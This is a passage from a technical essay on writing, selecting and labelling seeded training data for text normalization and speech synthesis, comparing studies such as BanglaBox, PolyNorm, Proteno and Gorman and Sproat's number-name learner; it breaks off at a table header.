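The learned map in the digit study was a simple version of this. Cody and Freeman went further by replacing all the original factors with learned ones. They used three methods that move items of the same class closer together and items of different classes farther apart, then measured coverage in the new space. The difference in coverage between right and wrong answers was larger than with the original factors in 10 of 18 cases, about the same in five, and smaller in three, all on the rice data. These counts favor the learned factors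 because the researchers kept the best of the three methods in each case. The methods also learned from the whole data set, including the correct labels of the test items, which a designer wouldn't have for future inputs.

*Dataset Bias and Coverage*, part of the documentation for the software library DataEval, defines coverage solely as how well a data set fills the relevant regions of the embedding space. In an example from the library's guide *How to detect undersampled data subsets*, the tool picks out the least-covered 0.5% of 2,000 images. Such a cutoff always selects some images, so a person still has to look at them and decide whether they reveal a real gap. Researchers have also proposed coverage measures based on internal representations for safety tests of language models.

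Embeddings can reveal a factor nobody thought to list, such as the Buddhist year in Thai dates, if the network represents it. But a measure computed only on the training set can't detect a format that is missing entirely, only an isolated example. To find the missing Thai digits, the designer would also have to embed the callers' input and look for dates far from any training example. The designer would then have to work out what those dates have in common, whereas a list of missing pairs already includes the script.

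## Writing and labelling seeded data

Once a designer knows which combinations are missing, someone has to write sentences that contain them and supply the correct answers. The work usually runs in a loop:

1. Choose the target formats from the missing combinations that the current model gets wrong.
2. Generate candidate sentences that contain them.
3. Supply the correct answer for each sentence, as spoken wording or as a recording.
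4. Check the sentences and answers, and repair or discard the bad ones.
5. Measure which target formats the accepted examples cover.
6. Generate more sentences for the formats that are still missing.

The order of the steps can vary. A template can produce a sentence and its answer together, and a studio usually checks sentences before paying an actor to read them.

### Choosing which sentences to record

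Recorded data is expensive partly because people have to listen to all of it. *A Unified Framework for Collecting Text-to-Speech Synthesis Datasets for 22 Indian Languages* (Sathiyamoorthy, Mohana and colleagues, 2024) reports that verifying ten hours of audio takes about 20 days at six to eight hours a day. That is 12 to 16 hours of work for each hour of audio.

Speech developers therefore collect far more sentences than they can record, then pick a short recording script, the list that a speaker reads aloud. Most use a greedy method like the one Asudeh and colleagues used to fill gaps, adding at each step the sentence that brings in the most new units. The units are usually sounds, such as diphones, but they can also be written formats. Suppose a designer wants a script that contains a date, a price, a clock time, a part number, a telephone number and a measure, and has five candidates:

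| | Candidate sentence | New formats at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pick up part AX-4071 by 5:30 pm on 03/04/2026 and pay $45.50. | **4** | in script | in script |
| B | Call (415) 555-1212 by 03/04/2026 to claim your $45.50 refund. | 3 | **1** | in script |
| C | Test part AX-4071 at 2 mA before 5:30 pm. | 3 | 1 | **1** |
| D | Your refund of $45.50 will arrive on 03/04/2026. | 2 | 0 | 0 |
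| E | The shop closes at 5:30 pm. | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The designer takes sentence A first because it adds four formats, leaving only the telephone number and the measure missing. B and C each add one of these, so the designer takes B, which comes first in the list, and then C. The script has three sentences, although B and C alone contain all six formats.

Finding the shortest script is another NP-hard problem, but the greedy method's script is at most 1 + ln *n* times as long as the shortest one, where *n* is the number of units to cover. *Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (2026), which uses the same method to choose customer-service dialogues, derives this limit. For 1,655 units the limit is about 8.4 times, but real scripts come much closer to the shortest length. In *Comparing Set-Covering Strategies for Optimal Corpus Design* (2008), a stronger optimization method improved on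 greedy scripts for English by only 3.9 to 9.7%.

When a dataset is cut down, how many rare items remain depends on the selection criteria. Francois and Boeffard (2001), in *Design of an optimal continuous speech database for text-to-speech synthesis*, cut 311,572 sentences to 12,217 while keeping ten examples of each of the most frequent triphonemes (three sounds in a row). The smaller set contained only 25% of the original's distinct triphonemes because the criteria did not cover the rare ones.

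Kominek and Black (2004), in *The CMU Arctic Speech Databases*, tried to cover every diphone. They took 168,000 utterances from out-of-copyright books and kept the 52,000 that were easy to read aloud, meaning 5 to 20 words long with no unusual words. A greedy pass chose 668 sentences, and a second pass over the remainder chose 629 more, so that most diphones would appear at least twice. After trial recordings, they trimmed the list to 1,132 sentences, short enough to record in a day. These contained 1,339 of the 1,655 possible diphones, or 81%. Writing 73 extra sentences to fill the worst gaps added only 24 diphones. The rarest diphones tend to occur in sentences that are awkward to read, and Kominek and Black doubted that the very rarest were worth collecting.

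A script that covers the sounds of a language may contain no rare written formats. Sathiyamoorthy and colleagues plotted the 20 rarest sounds in each language's text and added material until at least 50 sentences contained them. But their editors wrote out all numbers, dates, symbols and abbreviations in words, and removed uncommon words. The resulting text would give a model examples of every rare sound but no dates written like "03/04/2026".

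### Fourteen weeks of filling gaps

Selection can only find what the collected text already contains. For *BanglaBox*, Ahmed, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) had language models write new sentences for whatever was missing, every week for 14 weeks. Their targets included conjuncts, the letters that Bangla script forms by fusing two or more consonants. There are about 300, and some sound different from the consonants they contain, so a model has to learn them one by one, like unit abbreviations.

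At the start of each week, the prompts listed the conjuncts and sound sequences that the script still covered poorly and supplied words containing them. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 90% of the sentences, GPT-4o wrote about 7%, targeting rare conjuncts, and Claude Opus wrote about 3%, mostly dialogue. Automatic checks rejected 6,807 of the 206,943 candidates, nearly half of them for characters outside a permitted set, and two human reviewers read the rest. Thirteen professional voice actors then recorded 367 hours of speech from the script.

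The group set each conjunct's target frequency at 70% of its natural frequency plus 30% of an equal share, which is one in 300 when there are 300 conjuncts. Common conjuncts stay common under this formula. A conjunct that naturally accounts for one in 100,000 gets a target of about one in 1,000, a hundred times its natural rate.

Even a generator that receives an explicit list of gaps fills the last ones slowly. The script contained about 70% of the conjuncts in week 1, 77% in week 5, 80% in week 8 and at least 85% in week 14. It gained about 45 conjuncts over that period and still lacked about 45 at the end. Nearly all the missing ones were in the rarer half, of which the script had only about 73%, compared with at least 97% of the 150 most common.

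Most of the benefit seems to have come from generating the sentences rather than selecting them. When Ahmed and colleagues reversed the priorities in their selection method, 1.5% of the chosen sentences changed and coverage moved by less than 0.1 percentage points. This is unsurprising if the script used almost everything the language models wrote, because either set of priorities would then choose nearly the same sentences.

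In tests, the finished speech model pronounced 97.7% of sounds correctly in frequent conjuncts, 94.3% in moderately common ones and 88.2% in rare ones. Frequency may not be the only cause of the gap, since many of the rare conjuncts combine three consonants and are probably harder to say. The system also uses rules to spell out numerals before the speech model receives them, so the project provides evidence about rare conjuncts but not rare dates. The same loop would work for date formats if the weekly list contained missing pairs of values instead of missing conjuncts.

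### Templates, human writers and language models

The most exact way to write seeded data is with a template, a sentence with a blank that a program fills. For "Your appointment is on ___", the program might choose the date 4 March 2026 and a format with the day first, hyphens and Thai digits. It writes ๐๔-๐๓-๒๐๒๖ in the blank and produces the reading from the same choices. Those choices specify which number is the day, so the reading is right as long as the program is. The program can also produce each format exactly as often as the designer wants.

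A grammar produces more varied sentences than a single template. In *Towards Optimal TTS Corpora*, Cadic, Boidin and d'Alessandro (2010) generated recording scripts with finite-state transducers, a kind of grammar that outputs text, with a person steering the process. For the same coverage, their scripts were 30 to 40% denser than scripts selected from existing text, but steering took a lot of the person's time.

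Human writers usually work from a checklist. In *Dialogs*, Shigabeev and Latyshev (2026) recorded 20.6 hours of Russian conversation for training voice assistants, using a checklist that included numbers, addresses, new words, and English brand and product names. GPT-3.5 helped draft the scripts, and three puppet-theater actors improvised from them. This method gives natural speech but loose control over formats, because one price could satisfy the entry for numbers, and an actor may leave that price out. Designers who use this method should measure coverage on transcripts of the recordings, because the actors depart from the scripts.

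Language models make it easy to produce varied sentences. AssemblyAI, a speech recognition company, used them to write training data for inverse text normalization, which turns recognized words such as "five five five" back into "555". In *Universal-2-TF*, Khare, Peyash and colleagues (2025) found too few card numbers, telephone numbers and email addresses in their ordinary text sources, so they had several language models write text full of them. Synthetic text made up about 2.0 billion of the 10.2 billion words of training data.

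Labeling is easier when the task is to turn spoken forms back into written text, because the original text is the label. Khare and colleagues describe making training pairs by running written text through NVIDIA's rule-based normalizer to get the spoken form, which becomes the model's input. If the rules make a mistake, it ends up in the input, and the label is still correct. In the first *CosyVoice 3* method, a mistake in the rules ends up in the label.

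On 2,000 in-house test samples of each type, the finished model did much better than NVIDIA's rules for the same task. The error rates below cover only words that need conversion.

| Type | NVIDIA's rules | Universal-2-TF |
|---|---|---|
| Card numbers | 72.6% | 19.0% |
| Email addresses | 63.1% | 19.7% |
| Telephone numbers | 56.0% | 18.4% |
| Social security numbers | 57.2% | 18.8% |

The synthetic text may explain much of the result, but Khare and colleagues did not train a version of the model without it, and the model also learned from billions of words of real text.

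Developers can also create new examples by changing the text of existing recordings. In *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026), the SII-OpenMOSS team describes a speech model trained on millions of hours of audio, mostly from the web. After filtering, the data still lacked several things that users need:

- Messy text, such as "Iwant to knowwhere it is". The team added stray spaces, line breaks, odd characters and faulty punctuation to existing transcripts, and deleted some correct punctuation.
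- Phonetic spelling, which users type to control pronunciation. The team replaced some words with pinyin (Chinese in Latin letters) or the International Phonetic Alphabet.
- Single words and single characters, which are rare in web recordings. The team added short recordings of these.
- Pairs of clips in the same voice, which teach a model to imitate a speaker. The team matched each clip with an extract from another clip of the same person.

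For messy text and phonetic spelling, the team kept the original audio. A speaker would say the same words either way, so the recording is still the correct target. The second *CosyVoice 3* method relies on this too when it puts written forms back into transcripts. But the new text has to match the spoken wording. If a British speaker says "the fourth of March twenty twenty-six", the text should be "04/03/2026", and a program that always puts the month first would create incorrect training examples.

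### PolyNorm and the loop that follows errors

In *PolyNorm*, Wong, Alshehri and colleagues at Apple (2025) used written examples both to test a system and to improve it. They wanted to replace hand-written normalization rules in eight languages with a general language model. They gave the model an instruction, a set of worked examples and the sentence to convert, without training it further.

The group first tried to build a test set by machine-translating examples from the Kestrel data, but most translations were unusable. It then had the language model DeepSeek-R1 write pairs of written and spoken sentences in 27 categories, including dates, currencies, legal references, chemical formulas, musical notation and sports scores. Each language has 20 examples per category, or 540 in total. Apple's language experts then edited and verified every example. The text follows local conventions, so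 French prices have a decimal comma and the currency sign after the number.

The prompts included a separate set of 80 to 100 examples per language. Experts also checked these examples, which came from the better translations and from DeepSeek-R1. In each round that followed, experts then compared the model's output with the correct answers on development data and looked for categories or patterns with many errors. The group added or revised prompt examples for those categories and ran the model again.

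The table gives word error rates on the 540 test examples, with character error rates for Chinese and Japanese. The baseline is the rule-based normalizer in Apple's Siri.

| Language | Siri's rules | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, second round | GPT-4o, third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 10.74% | 7.18% | 4.24% | 4.17% |
| American English | 9.84% | 6.60% | 5.23% | 4.28% |
| Mexican Spanish | 11.92% | 11.19% | 8.45% | 7.69% |
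| French | 9.72% | 7.70% | 5.73% | 5.65% |
| Italian | 15.02% | 8.33% | 5.12% | 4.56% |
| Lithuanian | 10.04% | 10.54% | 12.22% | 6.99% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 11.36% | 6.65% | 6.33% | 5.05% |
| Japanese | 17.49% | 10.78% | 12.32% | 7.88% |

By the third round, GPT-4o had a lower error rate than the rules in every language. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did too, except in Lithuanian. Newer models would probably need fewer examples.

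The last round helped Lithuanian and Japanese a great deal but French and German hardly at all. Wong and colleagues published error rates from both rounds for seven categories in each language. Of the 56 rates, 36 fell, 7 stayed the same and 13 rose. In Mexican Spanish, the error rate on sports scores rose from 6.3% to 11.6%. With 20 sentences in a category, a few words can produce a change that large, so the figures don't show whether new examples for one format damaged another. The experts' reviews also led to corrections in the test set itself, which may account for some of the changes.

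The comparison with Siri's rules somewhat favors the language models. The rules were older than the test set, and nobody had tuned them to it. The test also accepts only one convention, and the prompt examples showed the language models which one to use. For "05/20/2023", the correct answer is "may twentieth twenty twenty three", and "the twentieth of may two thousand and twenty three" counts as an error. Some errors the group lists for the rules are serious, such as reading a French table tennis score of 11-9 as "eleven minus nine". Others are minor, such as using the Lithuanian word for "is" in place of "equals". Word error rate does not distinguish serious errors from minor ones, so the table does not show which system makes fewer unrecoverable errors.

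A loop that adds examples wherever errors appear can also overfit to the errors in a small sample. *Error-driven Fixed-Budget ASR Personalization for Accented Speakers* (2021) describes how to choose sentences for a person with an accent to record, to adapt a speech recognizer to their speech. Choosing by predicted error alone would favor whatever went wrong in the first few recordings, so the selection rule gives a sound less weight as it becomes more common in the chosen set. After 500 occurrences, one more counts for about 37% as much as the first. A designer could limit the number of examples of each date format in the same way.

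### How written examples go wrong

A program that puts 1,000 dates into "Your appointment is on ___" produces the same sentence 1,000 times with only the date changed. The model may learn to read dates well only after those words. Ahmed and colleagues rejected any sentence too similar to one they already had, a check that would remove most of a template's output.

Language models write more varied sentences, but the numbers they invent can be repetitive. Khare and colleagues illustrate their system with the card number 3456-7890-1234-5678, whose digits count upward. The last seven digits of a telephone number in PolyNorm, 442-789-0123, also count upward. A model can get numbers like these right by guessing the next digit, so they make poor training examples and tests. A designer can avoid this by having the language model leave a blank in the sentence for a program to fill with random digits.

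Wrong answers do more harm in seeded data than in a large scraped set, because each format has so few examples. If 6 of a format's 30 examples have the wrong reading, a fifth of what the model learns about that format is wrong. Khare and colleagues print an example labelled "15-Digit Credit Card Numbers" in which the spoken input has 16 digits and their model's output has 15, because it dropped a zero. The output is grouped like a real 15-digit card number, so a reader would have no reason to doubt it. A pair like this in the training data would teach the model to drop digits. A program that compared the digits in the input and the answer would catch the error.

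Rules for settling disagreements can also put errors where they do the most damage. Shigabeev and Latyshev had three people label the style of each recording in Dialogs, such as neutral, happy or afraid. When all three disagreed, the recording got the rarest label, which was meant to help the model learn rare styles. If that happened for 1% of the 11,796 recordings, about 12 minutes of disputed audio would go almost entirely into the small categories. The whole "fear" category has only about 9 minutes. Using the same rule for date formats would put the most doubtful examples into the formats with the fewest good ones.

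Another problem is that a sentence can contain a correct format but still be one that nobody would write. The greedy method makes this more likely because it selects sentences that pack in many formats, like sentence A in the table. TIMIT, a speech collection from 1986, has 450 sentences that pack in as many sound combinations as possible. Kominek and Black considered it poorly suited to speech synthesis because the sound sequences were often so unusual, so they built their own script from fiction.

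Filters that keep sentences natural can remove the rare formats a designer wants. Ahmed and colleagues rejected sentences with too low a probability under a Bangla language model and sentences with characters outside a short list. Both checks make sense for ordinary speech, but a strange serial number is always improbable, and their list has no euro sign. The designer should run such checks on the sentence without the formatted text, then check that text separately.

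The hardest problem to notice is a test set that comes from the same process as the training set. If one language model writes both, they share its biases, and any format it never produces is missing from both. PolyNorm partly runs this risk, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote the test set and some of the prompt examples, and the same team of experts may have checked both. Human editing corrects wrong readings, but it doesn't add a format that the model left out and the editor didn't think of.

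The coverage measure can be circular in the same way, because a method that chooses sentences to cover a list will score well on that list. *Structure Before Sampling* (2026), which compares ways of choosing speech training data in Bangla and English, avoids this by also measuring coverage on sentences held out from the selection methods. It also leaves out single sounds, because every method covered all of them at every training set size. It focuses on the rarest quarter of sound pairs, which account for only 0.1% of all pairs in the Bangla text and 0.35% in the English.

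The safest test sentences come from a different source than the training sentences, ideally from users. Ahmed and colleagues also tested their speech model on natural Bangla text, because language models had written all the studio scripts. The model got 2.5% of characters wrong on the natural text and 2.2% on test sentences written by a language model. The small gap is reassuring about the style of the sentences, but it is weaker evidence about rare formats, because ordinary text contains few of them.

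## Seeded data compared with scraped data and hand-written rules

A seeded example takes more work to produce than a scraped one because someone has to choose its format and check its answer. Few experiments directly test whether a model learns more from a seeded example, and most of those also change something else, such as the kind of model or the amount of text.

### Three hundred number names

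Gorman and Sproat (2016), in *Minimally Supervised Number Normalization*, compared ways of learning to read whole numbers aloud. They used Russian number names to train two neural networks and a learner that builds a finite-state grammar, then tested them on the same 1,000 randomly generated numbers. The smallest training set had 300 examples, made up of the numbers up to 200 and 100 more that the researchers picked to cover a wide variety of constructions. They wanted the set to resemble what a native speaker might supply when asked for everything essential.

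| Training examples | Simpler network | Network with attention | Finite-state learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 from web text | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 9,000 generated at random | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 chosen | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 100% |

The percentages give the share of numbers read with the right value. The 28,000 examples included 56% of the test numbers, so memorization may explain part of that row's result. The 9,000 examples included none of the test numbers.

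Gorman and Sproat say their learner needs several orders of magnitude less data than a network, but this test shows a smaller gap. The network with attention was perfect with 9,000 examples, 30 times as many, and might have needed fewer, since the researchers tried nothing between 300 and 9,000. The larger claim rests on a preliminary experiment in which a network learned Russian numbers in every case and gender from 22 million examples. The researchers had that many because an existing rule system could label them, and they did not check whether fewer would be enough. Even this set had too few numbers of three digits or fewer, and the network did poorly on them until the researchers added 240,000 examples. It still made a few errors, such as reading 9801 as 9701.

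The simpler network's errors on the 1,000 test numbers all gave the wrong number too, so the right number can't be recovered from them. The finite-state learner made about two errors in 1,000 in Russian, and both kept the right value. In one, it read 70,477,170 with the word for "million" in the wrong grammatical form.

This experiment mainly compares learners, not training data. Gorman and Sproat never trained the finite-state learner on 300 randomly chosen numbers, so we can't tell how much their careful choice of examples helped. The networks learned almost nothing from the 300 hand-picked examples, so a well-chosen set is not enough by itself.

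### Why 300 examples were enough

The finite-state learner started with a list of the basic number words and their values, which the researchers could find in English-language Wikipedia articles. It also had a built-in assumption that number names work by adding and multiplying. French shows how this helps. The French for 97 is "quatre-vingt-dix-sept", literally "four twenty ten seven". From this one example, the learner does the following:

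1. It lists ways to build 97 from sums and products, such as 90 + 7, 80 + 10 + 7 and 4 × 20 + 10 + 7.
2. It lists ways to combine the values of the words in order, such as 4 + 20 + 10 + 7 = 41, 4 + 20 + 10 × 7 = 94 and 4 × 20 + 10 + 7 = 97.
3. It keeps whatever is on both lists, here only 4 × 20 + 10 + 7.
4. It records the rules behind that combination, and uses them for other numbers.

The learner also treats the teens, the tens and the powers of ten as classes, so after seeing "thirteen thousand" and "fourteen million" it can produce "fourteen thousand". An ordinary network has to learn from examples that a digit's position matters and that number words combine arithmetically. Gorman and Sproat marked the place of each digit in the networks' input, so that 2034 became 2C3A4, but this made no difference.

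The built-in structure affects which examples are useful. "Two hundred two" fits both 2 × 100 + 2 and 2 + 100 × 2, so the learner ignores it, whereas "two hundred three" fits only 2 × 100 + 3. Counting formats would not distinguish the two examples. Gorman and Sproat suspected that fewer than 300 examples would be enough. Finding the smallest sufficient set appears to be the same kind of problem as finding the shortest recording script, and they thought a greedy method could shrink their set.

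The system learned from more than the 300 examples. Russian and Georgian number words have several forms, and the system chose among them with a small language model built from the 9,000-example set. That choice affects a number's wording but can't change its value. The arithmetic applies only to numbers, so a designer would have to build in different knowledge for units or part numbers.

### A small random sample

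In *Proteno*, Tyagi, Bonafonte and colleagues (2021) built a normalizer at Amazon for languages with little labeled data. It splits text at spaces and wherever the type of character changes, so "1/1/2020" becomes five pieces, and annotators write the spoken form of each. A class then determines how each piece is read. People write 10 to 15 of the classes, such as cardinal numbers and spelled-out letters, and the program creates the rest from the data. If an annotator labels "12" as "December" and no existing class gives that reading, the program adds a class that accepts only "12" and always outputs "December". A network chooses the class from the context, but only among classes that accept the piece, so the dollar sign can never come out as "pounds".

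For English, they took a random sample of 300,000 tokens from the Wikipedia data that Sproat and Jaitly had labeled with Kestrel, and trained on 60% of it. Those 180,000 tokens are less than 2% of the 10 million that Zhang and colleagues at Google used for their network. The training counts for each class below are approximate.

| Class | Training examples | Proteno | Google's network |
|---|---|---|---|
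| Dates | 11,000 | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| Letter sequences | 4,300 | 79.2% | 97.5% |
| Cardinal numbers | 2,000 | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Measures | 380 | 96.1% | 97.2% |
| Decimals | 360 | 90.0% | 100% |
| Ordinal numbers | 200 | 73.1% | 98.1% |
| Digit sequences | 70 | 41.3% | 86.4% |

Tyagi and colleagues blame the low scores for ordinals and digit sequences on a shortage of examples, which leads the network to read them as cardinal numbers. They suggest a more even mix of the three types but did not test it. The table only partly supports their explanation, since measures did well with about 380 examples while letter sequences did badly with more than ten times as many. Letter sequences may be harder because the network has to determine whether to spell out each new abbreviation or say it as a word.

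The comparison with Google's network is rough because the test sets differ. Tyagi and colleagues could use only text with labels that they were able to match to their smaller pieces, which may have removed some of the hardest expressions. The digit-sequence score is based on fewer than 50 test cases.

This small scraped sample had the expected gaps. For Spanish, the group instead picked Wikipedia sentences rich in expressions that need converting, until those expressions made up 27% of the tokens. They trained on about 81,000 tokens, and the best version got 0.9% of words wrong on held-out sentences, compared with 2.3% for the existing production system, which had 1,700 lines of hand-written rules. This is the clearest case here of a small selected set beating rules, although the test sentences came from the same collection and followed the same annotators' conventions. The group did not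 train on a random Spanish sample of the same size, so the result does not show how much the selection helped.

### Chosen and random examples for the same model

Before choosing the prompt for their comparison of GPT-4 with Kestrel, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA tested several prompts on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, using 1,000 Wikipedia sentences and changing only the examples in the prompt. For some prompts, they drew sentences at random until the examples covered all 15 common types of expression once, twice or three times. For others, they drew the same number of sentences at random, regardless of the types they contained. The prompt lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

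| Examples per type | Sentences in prompt | Covering every type | Prompt length | Random | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 88.8% | 877 | 87.1% | 542 |
| 2 | 28 | 91.1% | 1,646 | 88.7% | 1,142 |
| 3 | 40 | 90.5% | 2,381 | 88.9% | 1,586 |

Covering every type gained 1.6 to 2.4 points. The random prompts were shorter, which could explain some of the gain. But at nearly equal length, 28 covering sentences (1,646 tokens) scored 91.1% and 40 random sentences (1,586 tokens) scored 88.9%, so the extra text does not seem to be the reason.

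The gain is still small and uncertain. The 2.4-point difference is 24 sentences out of 1,000, and if the two results were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in either direction about 8% of the time. All the scores also measure exact agreement with Kestrel. When the group later checked 692 disagreements between GPT-3.5 and Kestrel by hand, only 264 were real errors. Examples of every type may have helped partly by showing the model which of several acceptable readings Kestrel uses.

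Using whole sentences instead of joined fragments made little difference. When the group joined fragments of text into artificial sentences that covered every type, these scored 89.8%, 90.4% and 89.8%. Asking the model for 20 answers and keeping the most common one raised the best score from 91.1% to 92.1%, about half the gain from covering every type instead of using random sentences.

*Structure Before Sampling* describes a larger effect, but for sounds in recorded speech rather than written formats. The method links each recording to the 15 others with the most similar sounds and finds groups of closely linked recordings. Each group supplies a share of the selected hours in proportion to its length. Within a group, the method starts with the recording richest in rare sounds, then keeps adding the one least like those already chosen. The two comparison methods select the same number of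 hours, one at random and the other by adding whichever recording makes the mix of individual sounds most even.

| Method | Rare Bangla pairs covered, 10% budget | Bangla characters wrong, 20% budget | Rare English pairs covered, 10% budget | English characters wrong, 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped selection | 89.5% | 3.93% | 73.8% | 2.96% |
| Even mix of sounds | 73.2% | 4.62% | 55.0% | 3.30% |
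| Random | 49.9% | 4.90% | 46.3% | 3.39% |
| All recordings | 100% | 4.47% | 100% | 2.84% |

Bangla has 194 rare pairs. At the 10% budget, grouped selection covered about 174 of them and random selection about 97. Grouped selection also improved the synthesized speech, though the researchers trained speech models only at the 20% budget, where the coverage gap was smaller (96.0% against 69.8%). They had each model read 500 held-out sentences, transcribed the audio with a speech recognizer and counted the wrong characters. The recognizer gets 3.42% of characters wrong even on real Bangla recordings, and grouped selection removed about two thirds of random selection's error above that level. In English, where the recognizer gets 1.85% wrong on real recordings, grouped selection removed a little over a quarter of the error above that level.

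The character error rate covers whole sentences, so it doesn't show that the rare pairs caused the improvement. The grouped selection favors short recordings and contains about a quarter more of them, which could also help. Each result seems to come from a single training run, so part of the difference may be chance variation between runs.

The Bangla model trained on the grouped selection also beat the one trained on all the recordings. Both models made the same number of passes over their data, so training on the full set took 4.5 times as long. In English, every model got the same number of training steps, and the one trained on the full set did slightly better. A well-chosen fifth of the data can thus come close to the whole and may save a lot of computing, but the evidence that it is better comes from one language and one training schedule.

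### Examples in the prompt of a large model

Gorman and Sproat's learner could learn from 300 examples because people had built the structure of number systems into it. A large language model may acquire that structure from its pre-training. To test this, Li and Sproat invented six languages, whose number names no model could have seen. The languages share a basic vocabulary but combine it differently. In the simplest, 2022 is "kei kero kei fotik sei", or "two thousand two ten two". Another puts the units before the tens, as German does, so 2022 is "kei kero sei pa keifti", or "two thousand two and twenty". Two others imitate Igbo, a West African language in which 1,000 is "one thousand" but 2,000 is "thousand two".

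For each language, the prompt contained about 45 chosen examples: the numbers from 1 to 30, the remaining tens, and a few larger numbers such as 101, 10,001 and 20,000. The model then produced the readings of 500 other numbers, by reasoning in one version of the test and by writing a program in the other.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, got almost no readings completely correct when it used programs, and its results were very poor in three of the six languages when it reasoned without one. Claude Opus 4.8, released eight months later, made no real errors in any of the six. Even with 500 correct answers out of 500 in a language, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence.

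Both models saw the same examples in the prompt, which did not change their parameters, so whatever allowed Opus 4.8 to generalize was already in the model. Li and Sproat assume that its training included trillions of tokens in many languages, including reference pages that explain how number names work. The number of examples a format needs therefore depends partly on the base model. Sproat had earlier found that many examples in the prompt, and even fine-tuning, did not completely fix number reading in less common languages.

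Opus 4.8's apparent errors in the two Igbo-like languages show that such a model chooses the ordinary reading when the examples leave a question open. Li and Sproat meant only the multiplier "one" to come before "thousand", but a bug in their program put every multiplier that begins with the digit 1 there, including 12 and 163. The prompt included 10,000 and 10,001, whose multiplier begins with 1, but for these two languages the researchers had accidentally left out 100,000, 100,001 and 200,000, which might have made the program's rule clearer. Opus 4.8 put 163 after "thousand", which Li and Sproat consider the natural choice, since they know of no real language with the rule their program applied. Developers usually want the ordinary reading, but a company whose part numbers follow an odd convention should include examples that rule it out.

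The result also does not show that a small speech model could learn from 45 examples. A developer who needs a small model could use a large one to write readings for the training data, as Sproat and Jaitly used Kestrel, but would then have to check those readings for mistakes.

### Rules that limit a network's choices

A developer can also combine rules with a trained network. Sproat and Jaitly did this for measures and money, where their network was prone to unrecoverable errors. They wrote a grammar of about 150 lines and a list of about 450 money and measure expressions. Gorman and Sproat's learner supplied the number names. For "24.2kg", the grammar permits only "twenty four point two kilogram" and "twenty four point two kilograms".

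The network produces a reading one word at a time. If the input is "200 kg" and the network has produced "two hundred", the filter gives "milligrams" an infinite penalty, so the network can't produce it next. The filter also gives a large reward for completing one of the permitted readings. If the grammar doesn't match the input, the filter doesn't restrict the network.

| Test | Expressions | Network alone | With the filter |
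|---|---|---|---|
| Measures, ordinary Wikipedia text | 142 | 97.2% | 99.3% |
| Money, ordinary Wikipedia text | 36 | 97.2% | 100% |
| Measures, sentences chosen to contain them | 979 | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| Money, sentences chosen to contain it | 312 | 96.5% | 97.1% |
| Measures absent from the training data | 865 | 96.1% | 97.9% |
| Money amounts absent from the training data | 471 | 95.5% | 95.5% |

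The gain from 97.2% to 99.3% on the 142 measures is only three expressions. Another version of the same network, trained on the same amount of data, scored 95.8%, so ordinary variation between training runs is almost as large as that gain. The test with 979 measures is more convincing, because errors fell from about 21 to 9. The filter corrected "eleven billion danish" to "eleven billion dirhams" for "11 billion AED", and "thirty two" to "thirty three" for "33 rpm".

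The filter had no effect where its grammar had no match. In the test with 979 measures, the errors it failed to fix were on rare formats that the grammar's writers had left out, such as "1/2 cc", "30'" for thirty feet, "7000 hg" and "600 billion kWh". Missing formats also explain most of the money amounts that did not improve. In three cases with Indian rupees, such as "Rs.149", the grammar matched but the reading was still wrong, probably because the right reading was not among the network's candidates.

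### Covering grammars

A covering grammar lists the reasonable readings of an expression and leaves a trained model to choose between them. It takes much less work to write than a grammar that has to give the one right reading in each context. Wu, Gorman and Sproat (2016), in *Minimally Supervised Written-to-Spoken Text Normalization*, measured how much accuracy systems lose by using the simpler grammar. They wrote one grammar of about 700 lines for all languages. For instance, it allows the equivalent of "PM" either before the time, as in Chinese, or after it, as in English. To add a language, a native speaker fills in a short word list and about 300 number names.

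They compared this with full grammars that linguists had written for each language, and trained the same kind of model to choose between the readings. The error rates cover only words that come from expressions needing conversion.

| Language | Full grammar | Word error rate | Word list for the shared grammar | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,500 lines | 7.52% | 75 entries | 10.14% |
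| Russian | 4,100 lines | 14.85% | 220 entries | 17.66% |

The shared grammar made about a third more errors in English and a fifth more in Russian, an increase that may be acceptable for a language with no normalizer.

Wu and colleagues also tested invented training data, which they made by running the grammar backwards on speech transcripts to guess how people might have written each phrase. "One twenty", for example, could have been "120" or "1:20". With the same full grammar and a simple model for choosing readings, the English error rate was 8.59% with real written text and 8.80% with invented text. In Russian, the invented text did slightly better. Adjustments that require real text gave it a larger advantage and lowered the English error rate to 7.50%.

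The invented text did not show where one written expression ended and the next began. In one failure, the model chose "one nine one one nine millimeter" as the reading of "1911 9mm" instead of "nineteen eleven nine millimeter". Running the grammar backwards had produced the written form "19119 mm", and people in this data usually read five-digit numbers digit by digit.

Zhang and colleagues at Google went further in 2019 and learned most of the covering grammar from data. People still write the rules that turn "Jan 4, 1999" into a record with the month, day and year. The program then compares the record with the spoken form, "January the fourth nineteen ninety nine", using grammars it already has for months, ordinal numbers and years. It marks "the" as an extra word and stores the pattern of month, "the", ordinal number and year. It can then read any date of that form.

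To remove mistakes, the program discards any pattern it has seen fewer than 50 times. A date format that appears only 30 times in the training data therefore never enters the grammar unless someone adds it by hand or writes at least 20 more examples.

When the grammar is added to a network that is already trained, removing forbidden words before calculating the probabilities can affect which reading wins. Suppose the network gives "one two three" and "one twenty three" each a probability of 0.4 as readings of "123", and then gives a probability of 0.5 that the first ends there and 0.9 that the second does. The complete readings have probabilities of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so "one twenty three" wins. If the program removes forbidden words first, ending becomes certain in both cases and the two readings tie. The Google group therefore has the network calculate its probabilities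 over all words and removes the forbidden ones afterwards.

The grammar left overall accuracy unchanged at 99.84% on ordinary Wikipedia text but had a larger effect on a set of 70,000 newer sentences. In that set, Kestrel treated "5 kilograms" as one expression. The training data had mostly kept spelled-out units separate from their numbers, so this common phrase was a rare input format for the network.

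| Class, newer English sentences | Network alone | With covering grammar |
|---|---|---|
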